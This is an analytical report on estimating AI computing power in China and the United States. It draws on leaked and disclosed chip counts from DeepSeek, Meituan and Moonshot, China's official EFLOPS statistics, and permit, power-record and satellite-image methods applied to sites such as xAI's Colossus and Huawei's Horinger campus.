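That budget was almost a year old by November 2026 and may be out of date. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) mentions that ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips. If the agreement covered a single year, memory from one supplier would take up nearly 30% of the reported budget. Either the deal runs for several years or ByteDance is spending more than the reported budget. CXMT recently listed its shares, so its future accounts may help show which is true, much as Broadcom's accounts helped reveal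 Google's purchases.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for building models close to the best American ones at a fraction of the apparent cost. The belief that it needed very few chips came largely from the technical report for its V3 model, which said that training took 2.788 million hours of H800 time on a cluster of 2,048 chips. That works out to 1,361 hours, or about 57 days, on the full cluster. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost about $5.6 million.

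DeepSeek had written that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded the chips needed to serve users, but many readers took it for the cost of the company's whole effort. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham suggest that the final training run may be a fifth or less of the compute that goes into a model. If it was exactly a fifth for V3, the project used about 14 million chip-hours, which 10,000 H800s could supply in two months. The disclosure sets a fairly low minimum for DeepSeek's chip holdings.

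Outsiders put the holdings much higher. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, said in a television interview that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it could not discuss openly because of the export controls. A few days later, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, of which only about 10,000 were H100s and the rest were roughly 10,000 H800s and 30,000 of the weaker H20s.

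Press coverage often treated the two claims as one. In computing power they are far apart:

- 50,000 H100s are 50,000 H100e.
- SemiAnalysis's mixture is 20,000 + (30,000 × 0.15), or about 24,500 H100e.

The second version is also much less damning, because only the 10,000 H100s would never have been legal to sell to China. Neither Wang nor SemiAnalysis published evidence that would let an outsider check the number. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s, but gave no figure. Nvidia answered that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

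#### The leaked transcript

In July 2026 DeepSeek raised money from institutional investors for the first time, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours answering their questions in private. A transcript soon circulated online. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek then paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated about the leak. This is good evidence that the meeting took place and that someone leaked what was said, but it doesn't guarantee that every number in the transcript is correct.

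According to the transcript, DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang described as equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series, the Blackwell generation. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked this ratio. If the chips were Ascend 910Cs, 16,000 of them would have the arithmetic speed of 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwells. If they were from Huawei's newer 950 series, which Liang mentioned, 4.5 to 5.1 of them would match one Blackwell, so the allocation would equal 3,100 to 3,600 Blackwells. Liang's figure falls between the two results. The fleet is equivalent to between 8,000 and 12,000 H100e.

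How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's depends heavily on the work they do. For running models, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Huawei Ascend 950DTs, so 16,000 of the Huawei chips would equal around 5,000 GB300s. For training frontier models, they put the ratio at eight or ten to one, so the same 16,000 chips would equal only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

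They also used DeepSeek's estimated revenue and published prices to calculate that its paying customers use between 3 and 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a day. They estimate that 16,000 Ascends could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with the larger version of DeepSeek's V4 model, or 11 to 17 trillion if most of the traffic went to the smaller version. The reported fleet is therefore about the right size, but the ranges are so wide that a fleet half or twice as large might also fit these estimates.

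DeepSeek has other chips besides these 16,000. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the company still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important training runs. If SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimate of DeepSeek's Nvidia chips was right and the company has kept them, the Huawei allocation would bring its total to about 35,000 H100e. That total combines a leaked figure with an unverified one, but it is far below the 1 million to 2.5 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025.

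### Meituan's technical report

Chinese companies sometimes disclose a chip count when it makes their engineering look good. In June 2026 Meituan, a food-delivery company listed in Hong Kong, disclosed that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. It did not name the chip, but said each had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and suggests the older 910B, which has 64, or a similar chip. At 0.34 H100e each, 50,000 Ascend 910Bs equal 17,000 H100e.

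Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked whether the claim was physically reasonable. A standard rule of thumb for the arithmetic needed to train a language model is:

training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens, so training took 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 10<sup>25</sup>, operations. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assumed that the chips achieved 30% of their rated speed, as Huawei has reported for one of its own training runs, and allowed for time lost to failures. They estimated that training required 1.7 million chip-days, which 50,000 chips could complete in about 33 days.

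The claim could therefore be true. But 25,000 chips could have done the same work in a little over two months, and Meituan hasn't published how long the run took. The calculation is much better evidence for the total amount of work than for the size of the cluster.

### Moonshot

Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, is another unlisted laboratory. In July 2026 the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips to train Kimi K3. Bloomberg reported more specific evidence in November, from financing documents that named Moonshot as a customer for banned hardware. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the documents.

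The documents describe a deal signed in August for Moonshot to rent 32 Super Micro servers with Nvidia B300 chips, among the most powerful Nvidia makes, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The rental was worth 432 million yuan, or about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimates is around 350% more than the going rate in the United States. The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, which is based in Beijing and presents itself online as a seller of DJI drones. Lingmeixin had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. It borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank to pay for them, with the servers and the Moonshot contract as security.

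Loan papers can be better evidence than anonymous briefings because a lender needs to know exactly what it can seize if the borrower stops paying, which is why these list the type of server, the number and the city. But a borrower has a reason to exaggerate, because a contract with a famous AI laboratory makes a loan much easier to get. Moonshot says that it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin and did not take part in or approve the financing. Its name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment. Someone may have corrected a false entry or hidden a true one. Nvidia and Super Micro both denied doing business with the companies involved, but their denials are weak evidence about hardware bought through middlemen. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained an American export license.

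Even if the documents are accurate, they account for very few chips. Servers of this type usually hold eight chips, so 32 would hold 256, or about 640 H100e. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 GB300s could train a model like Kimi K3 in around five days. At that rate, 256 similar chips would need more than two and a half years. The deal also came after the White House's accusation, so the accusation can't have been based on it. The deal suggests that Moonshot could obtain banned chips in China, but the documents don't show how many it has.

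A reported agreement with Alibaba would provide the use of 20,000 chips, almost 80 times as many as the Qingyang deal. Their computing power would be 3,000 H100e if they were H20s, or about 50,000 H100e if they were Blackwells. A national total would already count them as part of Alibaba's stock. Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong early in 2027, and its prospectus should at least show how much it pays for compute.

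### Reasons to exaggerate or conceal

A laboratory that is raising money wants investors to believe it has enough chips, but it may also want the public to believe it has very few, because building a good model on little hardware makes its engineers look exceptional. Liang's transcript and the V3 report reflect these two audiences, although both figures could be true if each mentions only some of the chips.

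Export controls give companies a stronger reason to stay silent. A Chinese company that admits to holding smuggled chips risks American sanctions, and its suppliers risk prosecution. The company may also face trouble with Beijing, which has been pushing companies to use Chinese hardware. A denial is therefore weak evidence on its own, because a company would issue one whether or not it had smuggled chips. A count of legal or Chinese-made chips is more believable as a minimum than as a total, since it leaves out any smuggled ones.

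American sources have interests too. Executives at rival laboratories can more easily explain a cheap Chinese success if it secretly relied on a huge number of chips. Officials who want tighter export controls benefit from evidence of smuggling, while those who defend the existing controls benefit from low estimates of what China has. Nvidia has argued for years that restrictions mainly help Huawei, so it benefits when Chinese chips look strong and smuggling looks rare.

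None of these motives means that a particular number is wrong. The better test is whether the number can be compared with something its source did not control. Liang's fleet can be compared with DeepSeek's traffic, and Meituan's cluster with the size of its model. Wang's claim of 50,000 H100s came with no such comparison, which is a good reason to give it little weight in a national total.

### Foreign access to Chinese corporate records

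Much of what outsiders know about smaller Chinese companies comes from registries and court records. Foreign researchers used to search these through commercial databases such as Qichacha, Tianyancha and Wind. In 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that China had restricted overseas access to some of this data, partly because American think tanks had been using it to study Chinese technology and the military. That year China also widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, and the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients. Foreign researchers can still ask a colleague in China to look something up, but the colleague now takes a larger risk.

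The restrictions barely affect the figures for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, because stock exchanges require those companies to publish them, but they matter much more for companies like Lingmeixin. Nobody searching for AI cloud providers would have thought to check a drone distributor or its liquor-selling supplier. Finding them means following loans, contracts and shareholders from one record to the next, which is difficult without a working database. The records can also change, as they did after Bloomberg's questions about Moonshot, so researchers who rely on a Chinese filing need to save a dated copy when they first find it.

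## China's official computing-power statistics

China's government publishes a national total for AI computing power several times a year. It usually gives the total in EFLOPS (a billion billion arithmetic operations per second) and sometimes in PFLOPS (a thousandth of that). *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reports the latest total from a government press conference, 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026.

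The United States publishes no such figure. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, attributes this to private ownership and differing measurement standards. But private companies also own much of China's hardware, so the more important difference is probably that China's government has data-center operators register their capacity.

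### Who counts, and what they count

The figures come from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecommunications and data centers, and the National Data Administration, which runs national data policy. Both report "intelligent computing power" (智能算力).

*智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), from CAICT, a research institute under the ministry, divides computing power into general computing, intelligent computing and supercomputing. Intelligent computing power is the part designed to train and run AI models, mostly on graphics processors and similar chips. It covers face recognition and translation as well as chatbots, and the totals are published without a list of the chips they include.

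Local figures start with data reported by the operators. In January 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) passed on the ministry's instructions for its 2024 survey. Companies had a week to enter each center with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts into an online register. That threshold of 250 kilowatts is enough for about 170 Nvidia chips at CoreWeave's 2024 ratio of power to chips, so the survey should include any cluster big enough to matter. The notice mentions no check on the companies' entries.

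A second reporting channel is harder to cheat because companies must serve customers with the computing power they report. A 2026 notice from the Shanghai Data Bureau sets this rule for companies that want to supply computing power through the city's scheduling platform, and requires them to report the type and amount they have. A similar national platform had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS by the end of March 2026, about 72% of the official total, according to CGTN (2026).

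### The series since June 2025

| End of | Total, EFLOPS | Added in the quarter | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | | MIIT |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 266 | MIIT, implied |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 | MIIT |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 | MIIT |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 | MIIT |

Vice-minister Xiong Jijun announced the first figure at an industry conference, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). The September 2025 figure follows from the ministry's statement that the total grew 146% in the year to September 2026. The December figure comes from a National Data Administration speech that a reader mentioned in the comments on ChinaTalk's article. The Administration repeated the figure in its June 2026 annual report, which Huanqiu quotes as giving 1.59 million PFLOPS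 at 16-bit precision. Another vice-minister, Zhang Yunming, gave the March figure on April 21, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The June 2026 figure is from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026).

### Why the total doubled in six months

Between June and December 2025, the total rose by 802 EFLOPS, the rated 16-bit speed of about 810,000 H100s. That is a lot of hardware for a country that had just lost access to the H20. You et al. put Huawei's chips for all of 2025 at 530,000 H100 equivalents. Other Chinese designers, smugglers and stockpiled H20s could have supplied some of the difference, but it is a large gap to fill in half a year.

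Part of the jump may come from switching between the two bodies. The head of a national data research institute put the total at 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) at the end of June 2026, up 50.9% since December, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). That growth rate implies a December total of 1,590 EFLOPS, which matches the Administration's figure, so the two figures seem to belong to one series. The ministry's figure for the end of June was 2,185 EFLOPS, about 9% lower. If the December figure was too high by the same proportion, the ministry's equivalent would have been about 1,450 EFLOPS. The quarterly additions would then be 394 and 434 EFLOPS instead of 536 and 292, which is much more consistent with steady construction.

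This can't be the whole explanation. The two bodies' figures nearly matched in August 2025, when the Administration's head gave 780,000 PFLOPS (Xinhua, *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally*, 2025). The ministry's own figures also rose 2.4-fold in the nine months to March 2026, fast enough to double in a little over seven months.

The ministry probably did not change its definition in those six months. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, labels the 788 EFLOPS as 16-bit, the same precision as the December figure. The ministry later reported 177% growth for the year to June 2026, which matches a starting point of 788 EFLOPS, so it had not revised that figure.

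Coverage could still have widened. The total would rise without any new chips if more operators registered, or if operators registered old equipment for the first time. The ministry was expanding its monitoring during this period. Neither body seems to have said how much of the growth came from better counting, so it is risky to treat the whole increase as new hardware.

### The break between 2024 and 2025

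The definition changed earlier. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that the ministry put China's total computing power at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power. Six months later, intelligent computing power alone was 788 EFLOPS.

The official figure rose by a factor of 8.8, mostly because of a change in numerical precision. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) labels the 280 EFLOPS as 32-bit. Chips do far fewer calculations per second with longer numbers. Nvidia's A100 is rated at 19.5 trillion standard 32-bit operations per second and 312 trillion 16-bit ones, so switching from 32-bit to 16-bit operations can multiply the same chip's contribution by 16.

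The research firm IDC had already put China's intelligent computing power at 725 EFLOPS for 2024, according to Huanqiu, eight times the ministry's number for the same year. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) is another clue. It set a target of 300 EFLOPS by 2025, 35% of it intelligent, or 105 EFLOPS. On the newer measure, China reached fifteen times that intelligent computing target. A chart that joins the two series therefore shows growth that comes largely from the change in measure.

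CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025) gives two totals for China's computing power in 2023. It gets 230 EFLOPS by counting data centers and 435 EFLOPS by counting six years of server shipments. Both totals cover all computing power, not just AI.

The current target is 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). To reach it from 2,592 EFLOPS, capacity would have to grow about 37% a year, compared with 146% over the latest year. The ministry may expect a sharp slowdown, or it may have chosen another target that is easy to beat.

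### Converting EFLOPS into H100s

An H100 is rated at 0.989 PFLOPS for dense 16-bit operations. The conversion for the end of 2025 is:

1,590,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.989 PFLOPS per H100 ≈ 1.6 million H100s

The September 2026 figure works out to 2.6 million. Nvidia's main AI chips run twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so for those chips this result equals the total in H100e.

The calculation assumes that operators entered dense ratings, but the official statements don't specify which rating they used. An H100's "sparse" rating, its higher speed when it can skip zeros, is 1.979 PFLOPS. If every operator used sparse ratings, the 1,590 EFLOPS would equal only about 800,000 H100s. Entering 8-bit speeds by mistake would have the same effect.

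Halving the total is an extreme case, because it requires every operator to have used the higher rating. A more general version is:

useful H100s = official PFLOPS × (1 − *s*/2) × (1 − *f*) ÷ 0.989

Here *s* is the share of the official total that is based on sparse ratings, and *f* is the share of the remainder that comes from chips too old or too specialized for large language models. If *s* is 50% and *f* is 20%, the result for December 2025 is about 960,000. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody outside the government knows the real ones.

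Old chips add to the total but provide little that a frontier developer can use. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, is rated at about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so eight of them count as one H100. Eight V100s scattered around a university cannot replace an H100 in a training cluster. Ordinary processors should be counted as general computing power, but an operator that included them in this total would inflate it further.

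In physical chips, the same 1,590 EFLOPS could be 1.6 million H100s, 4.7 million Ascend 910Bs or almost 11 million H20s.

### How far to trust the total

Local governments have reasons to report large numbers. Tao describes a central policy of building somewhat ahead of demand, with subsidies to speed up construction, and more than 30 cities developing AI computing centers. Provinces also set themselves public targets, which give officials little reason to question generous entries in the register. Guizhou, in the southwest, reported more than 150 EFLOPS in 2025, nearly triple its 2024 figure, and is aiming for 190 in 2026, according to China Daily (2026).

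Some of the capacity sits idle. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) finds that use varies widely between AI centers and singles out those built by local governments and state-backed platforms. The ministry reported an overall utilization rate of 71.4% for June 2026. This rate can't reliably be applied to the 2,185 EFLOPS, because it covers computing facilities in general and may measure something like the share of racks in use. A count of what China holds should include idle chips but not unfinished centers, and it is unclear whether the register always excludes those centers.

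Double counting is also possible, such as when a data-center landlord and the cloud company renting its halls both register the same machines. Registering by center should limit this, and there is no published evidence that it is common. Adding up the provincial figures would be a useful test, although provincial announcements often don't state the numerical precision. Guizhou's intelligent computing capacity is at least 135 EFLOPS. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives 65.5 EFLOPS, and the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) gives a total of 60. These three figures add up to about a sixth of the national figure for December 2025, so most of the capacity must be elsewhere.

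Despite these problems, the official total has an advantage over counts based on sellers' accounts because it starts from the data centers, so it can include any chip, regardless of who made it or how it arrived. Operators with smuggled Nvidia chips may leave them out, but they have less to fear from a Chinese ministry than from an American agency. The total appears to cover only facilities in China, not chips rented abroad.

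The ministry's figures since June 2025 are much more reliable for the trend than for the level, because a consistent bias in the ratings would cancel out of the growth rate. An analyst could reasonably treat the dense conversion as close to an upper limit on registered AI compute, unless many operators have failed to register. Comparing it with outsiders' chip counts is a separate test.

### The Top500 comparison

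In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that the official total was more than 6,000 times China's computing power on the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The newspaper raised the possibility of a "dark pool" of hidden compute. Dividing the official total of 1,882 EFLOPS by 6,000 gives about 0.31 EFLOPS for all the Chinese machines then on the list.

The Top500 ranks machines by their measured speed on a test that uses 64-bit numbers, while the official total adds up rated speeds at 16-bit precision. The newspaper estimated that 1,882 EFLOPS in the official total would be 120 to 230 EFLOPS by the Top500's standard, which lowers the ratio to roughly 400 to 700.

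Most of the remaining difference comes from which machines are entered in the TOP500 list. Entry is voluntary, and Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines. The June 2025 list had 46 Chinese systems, down from 63, and none were new. China's own ranking is more complete but also seems to lack the biggest systems. Its 100 machines totaled 1.406 EFLOPS in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*.

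Most commercial AI data centers in both countries don't enter the TOP500 list. Google's chips at the end of 2025, about 5 million H100e, had a combined 16-bit rating of around 4,900 EFLOPS. All 500 machines on the November 2025 list totaled 14.99 EFLOPS, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The newspaper's method would therefore give Google alone a "dark pool" about 330 times the listed total.

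In June 2026 a Chinese machine called LineShine took first place with 2.198 EFLOPS, seven times the earlier Chinese total. That one entry cut the ratio of the official figure to China's total on the list to less than 1,000. LineShine adds little AI computing power. It reached 7.92 EFLOPS on a test that allows lower-precision arithmetic, less than half the speed of the American machine El Capitan and about 0.4% of China's official AI total.

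## What permits, power records and satellite images show

China's official total depends on what data-center operators enter in a government register. Outsiders can also estimate computing power from individual data centers, because large ones are easy to spot. A large data center needs land, cooling equipment, backup generators and a lot of electricity, and in the United States the owner needs official permission for most of these. Analysts combine the permit records with satellite images to estimate how much power a site can supply, and then how many chips that power can run.

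### American permits and power records

The United States has no complete public register of data centers, so researchers have to search local ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to the group's database of AI data centers, draws on several of these kinds of record:

- **Air-quality permits:** Diesel generators pollute, so a data center normally needs a permit for its backup power. The permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each. Gas turbines need a permit too. Applications often include blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings.
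- **Grid and utility records:** Grid operators and utilities announce some large new connections. A utility may also need its state commission's approval to build power plants for one customer, as Entergy did in Louisiana for Meta's Hyperion data center.
- **Building and water permits:** These can show floor plans and the size of the cooling system.
- **Tax-abatement agreements:** A company that wants a tax break has to describe its project to the local government. Epoch AI used one of these agreements to study the Goodnight data center, which the developer Crusoe is building in Texas.

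Air permits are good evidence of a site's planned size, because companies often install enough backup generators to run the whole data center at peak demand. Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less true of the largest AI sites, where backup power can be well below peak demand. Plans also change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, so the original schedule became a poor guide to when the chips would arrive.

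### Permitted and observed turbines at xAI's sites

xAI's two large data centers near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, show how far the paperwork can differ from what is on the ground. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares permits for Colossus 1 with photographs of its gas turbines:

| Date | Turbines permitted | Turbines visible |
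|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 15 temporary | 35 |
| October 2025 | 15 permanent | 12 |

Local campaigners found the extra turbines by photographing the site from a plane. xAI began removing them after public complaints. An analyst who relied only on permits would have missed more than half of the turbines in April and counted three too many in October.

The local utility's records were a better guide to the site's power. Memphis Light, Gas and Water said in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts (MW) at Colossus 1, 8 MW through an existing substation and 142 MW through a new one. It expected to supply another 150 MW that fall. The Federation later estimated about the same capacity for a third substation, which looked roughly as big as the new one in an October 2025 satellite image. The Federation puts the site's capacity at 200,000 chips, so 300 MW would be 1,500 watts per chip, close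 to the 1,472 watts implied by CoreWeave's prospectus. The match is encouraging but rough, because the turbines could supply extra power.

The records for Colossus 2 are harder to follow because the data center is in Memphis but its turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. A search of Tennessee's air permits would miss them. Mississippi approved 41 turbines on March 10, 2026, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's timeline, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. In April the NAACP sued over 27 turbines that xAI had allegedly installed without the required permits. The lawsuit seeks up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026).

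SELC and Earthjustice, another environmental law group, represent the NAACP, so they are not neutral sources. But anyone can check a turbine count against a photograph. Earthjustice also cites thermal drone footage of unpermitted turbines running, which is stronger evidence because an ordinary photograph may not show whether a turbine is on.

On October 30, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's turbine lawsuit against xAI. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. The opposite finding might have let other companies run similar turbines without applying for a permit, removing one of the best public records of AI power use. The judge has not decided whether xAI broke the law. In November, Mississippi's permit board upheld the approval of the 41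 turbines (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026).

An analyst can't work out the number of chips at a site from a count of 27 or 41 turbines alone, because turbines vary in size, some may be spares, and the site may also draw power from the grid.

### Confidentiality agreements and redactions

Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before telling them who will occupy a site. They also apply through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. xAI's subsidiary in the Southaven lawsuit is called MZX Tech, so a search for "xAI" alone could miss some documents.

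Companies can also ask an agency to black out trade secrets, which may include the electrical load or the equipment model. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop The Oregonian newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centers used. It settled in December 2022 and released the figures, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water.

These practices delay analysts more than they stop them. A data center covered by a non-disclosure agreement still needs an air permit, and US law treats emissions data as public, so the number and size of the generators are usually left unredacted. Contracts between a data center's owner and its customers are much better protected. Epoch AI finds that the arrangement between an AI developer and a cloud company at a given site is often secret, so permits may identify the owner but not the user.

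Some local governments don't put permits online at all. Researchers then have to request them or rely on other evidence, mainly satellite images.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Epoch AI usually learns about a data center from news reports, company announcements, social media or other databases, and then looks for it in satellite images. After The New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for instance, researchers searched images of Madison County. They found a large area of cleared land with buildings that matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

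A data center can look like a warehouse from above. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten meters wide, which is enough to see cleared land and new roofs. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimeters or less. The Federation says a recent high-resolution image costs between hundreds and several thousand dollars, so most analysts can't check every site every week.

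The cooling equipment matters because almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than this equipment, such as power supplies and lights. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it has better evidence.

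Images of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Most results are less precise. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data, so its errors at new sites could be larger. Epoch AI also found that an estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, which gives a range of about 71 to 140 MW for an estimate of 100 MW. Going by product specifications, errors could be as large as a factor of two, because the same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on how its owner runs it.

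Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI first treated the units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers.

The best estimates use several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, including its own cooling and chip models and direct reports of the site's power. Their figures for total power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch AI chose 147 MW because it judged that figure the most trustworthy.

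### From power to chips

Epoch AI then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside an AI server, and the IT overhead covers other computing equipment in the building. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74 to cover both. A chip rated at 1,000 watts would therefore need 1,740 watts, and 100 MW would run about 57,000 of them.

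The result depends on which chips are inside, and Epoch AI usually has to infer this. It looks at what the owner was buying at the time and assumes that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. For example, it assumes a mix of two TPU models for a Google building that opened in early 2026.

Chips differ enough in computing power per watt to change the ranking of the biggest sites. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the world's largest known AI data center by IT power, with 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 had less IT power (946 MW) but more computing power (1,112,000 H100e, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle). That is about 850 watts per H100e at Colossus 2 and 1,270 at New Carlisle, which Amazon built around its own Trainium chips.

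These site estimates are not fully independent of the ownership figures based on company accounts. The earlier figure for xAI's chips came from Epoch AI's work on the Colossus sites, so comparing it with a later estimate for those sites would partly compare the method with itself. Epoch AI avoids circular reasoning by leaving such figures out when it infers the chips at a site.

#### Dating the start of each building

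A data center usually opens in stages, so Epoch AI dates each building separately. Satellite images show when workers clear the land, finish the roof and install the cooling units. Signs that a building is running include moving fans, water vapor above the cooling towers and, in some drone footage, heat.

These dates are often more reliable than company announcements. The developer Khazna announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete at a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image taken less than three weeks earlier showed that the foundations were unfinished. The Federation judges that the steelwork was only nearing completion around August, although Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures".

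Forecasts are less certain. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, November 2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026. The estimate in late November 2026 was about 20% lower.

### How much of the world the database covers

Epoch AI's database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Together they had about 2.5 million H100e, or around 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

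As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Sites missing from the database could therefore hold about 21% to 70% of the total. To estimate coverage, Epoch AI compares the compute it finds at data centers with the total it estimates from chip sales, so an error in either figure changes the result.

Adding up the sites listed in Epoch AI's database is not a sound way to compare the United States and China, because most of the database is American. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites in other countries to make the coverage more balanced, but sites are still easier to find where officials publish permits and local reporters write about them.

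### Huawei's Horinger campus

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, apply the method to a Huawei campus near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. Land clearing began in October 2023 in three zones, West, South and North. All three now contain nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the North zone have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye exclude them as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. An estimate of the campus's computing power based on the number of buildings or floor space would have been too high.

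They estimate the computing power of the other two zones in these steps:

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Find finished buildings with dense cooling | 4 buildings | Images |
| Estimate their IT power | 286 MW | Images and a model of typical cooling equipment |
| Check which buildings are running | 3 buildings | Images |
| Allow for empty racks | 170 MW in the 3 running buildings | Assumption based on a local average |
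| Infer the chips | 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs | Assumption based on Huawei's sales |
| Convert to H100e | about 81,000 H100e | Huawei's disclosures about its chips |

The evidence that the buildings are running is quite strong. Satellites often record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan blade appears in a slightly different place in each color, leaving colored "ghosts" in the image. Cottier and Bye saw these ghosts on cooling towers at all three buildings. One image also seems to show water vapor above a tower. A moving fan shows that equipment inside is producing heat, but not how much.

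The allowance for empty racks is weaker. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the database entry for the campus, uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the Horinger New Area, the development zone around it. Huawei's buildings might be fuller or emptier than that. The three running buildings would have about 107,000 H100e if full and about 53,000 if half full.

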